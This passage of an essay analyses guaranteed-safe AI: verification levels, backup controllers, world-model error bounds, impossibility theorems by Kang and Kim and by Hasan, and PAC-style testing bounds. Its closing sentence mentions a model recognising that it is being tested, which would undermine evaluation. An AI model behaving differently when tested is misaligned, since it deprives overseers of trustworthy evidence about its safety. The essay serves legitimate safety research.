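- a proof that an estimate will converge to a correct limit with enough computation, which corresponds to levels 6 and 7

The last kind gives no valid bound when the computation stops, because the estimate may still have missed a whole group of failures. ARIA's programme accepts such estimates only if they include adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to cause failures).

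Both sides agree that a guarantee may cover only a short time. According to the reply, that can be enough if a simpler backup controller is available. The verifier has to show only that the system stays in states from which the backup can recover, and repeats this check every few steps. This approach suits a power grid better than a chatbot, because a backup can't undo a message that someone has already read.

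The bound must also account for uncertainty about the world model. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. But the proof doesn't supply ε. Showing by observation that ε is at most 10⁻⁵, the level needed for 99% safety over 1,000 steps, takes about 300,000 independent steps without a model error. The paper also says designers should assume that conditions will change after deployment, and the observed steps may then no longer be representative.

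The proposal's defenders fairly point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets others challenge those beliefs. They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because the system's knowledge could be held in billions of parameters that no expert can audit.

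The two sides disagree less about language models than their titles suggest. The reply concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and secure software. Dickson accepts proofs about software, but the two sides still disagree about how far AI can extend the method to physical systems. Since they wrote, AI has become much better at finding proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts from a single model, many with proofs that a computer can check. This progress supports the reply's optimism about the verifier, but it doesn't answer Dickson's objection that the model and the specification are the hardest parts. The low share of correct translations suggests that he was right about the specification.

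### What the impossibility results rule out

Two papers from 2026 use mathematical logic to argue that complete verification of AI safety is impossible. Both contain a valid theorem, but neither shows that a particular system can't have a guarantee.

Kang and Kim start from Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given any program M, one can build a new program that first runs M in a harmless simulation and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe if and only if M stops. A procedure that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore also solve Turing's problem, so no such procedure exists. They add that, however good an AI system is at proposing attacks, a search that stops after a computable number of attempts will find no violation in infinitely many unsafe programs.

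The theorem concerns a single procedure for all programs, but engineers need a proof for only one program, which Kang and Kim stress is still possible. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out a violation. Proving those three facts covers every run without examining each one. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system containing an agent so that its safety is proved before deployment, rather than try to prove it afterwards.

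A real computer also has finite memory, so in principle someone could check all its states, but in practice there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible texts of 32 tokens.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers records that contain an input, the system's output and a policy. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that, for any fixed sound proof system and any large enough n, no proof can establish both that a record complies with the policy and that its complexity exceeds n. If such a proof existed, a short program could find one by searching through all proofs and then print the record. The record's complexity would then be at most n, which contradicts the proof.

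From this, Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record above a certain complexity. That doesn't follow, because a verifier has to prove only that the record complies, not that it is complex. Suppose the cart's record contains a million random digits from its sensors and the command "brake", and the policy requires that command. A program can confirm compliance by reading one word, however complex the digits are. If compliance with some other policy is hard to decide, the difficulty comes from the policy, not from the record's complexity.

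Hasan sensibly recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. But if the conclusion were correct, this design would fail too, because some compliant outputs would have no such proof in the verifier's system.

Neither theorem conflicts with a PAC safety claim, because the claim doesn't require a procedure that recognises every unsafe program. It allows a failure probability of up to ε and a probability of up to δ that the sample is misleading. If each test has a fixed time limit and a judge can recognise any violation within that time, 2,995 clean random tests support the same bound for a language model as for the cart. It is still hard to find a distribution of prompts that represents real use and to stop a model from recognising the tests.
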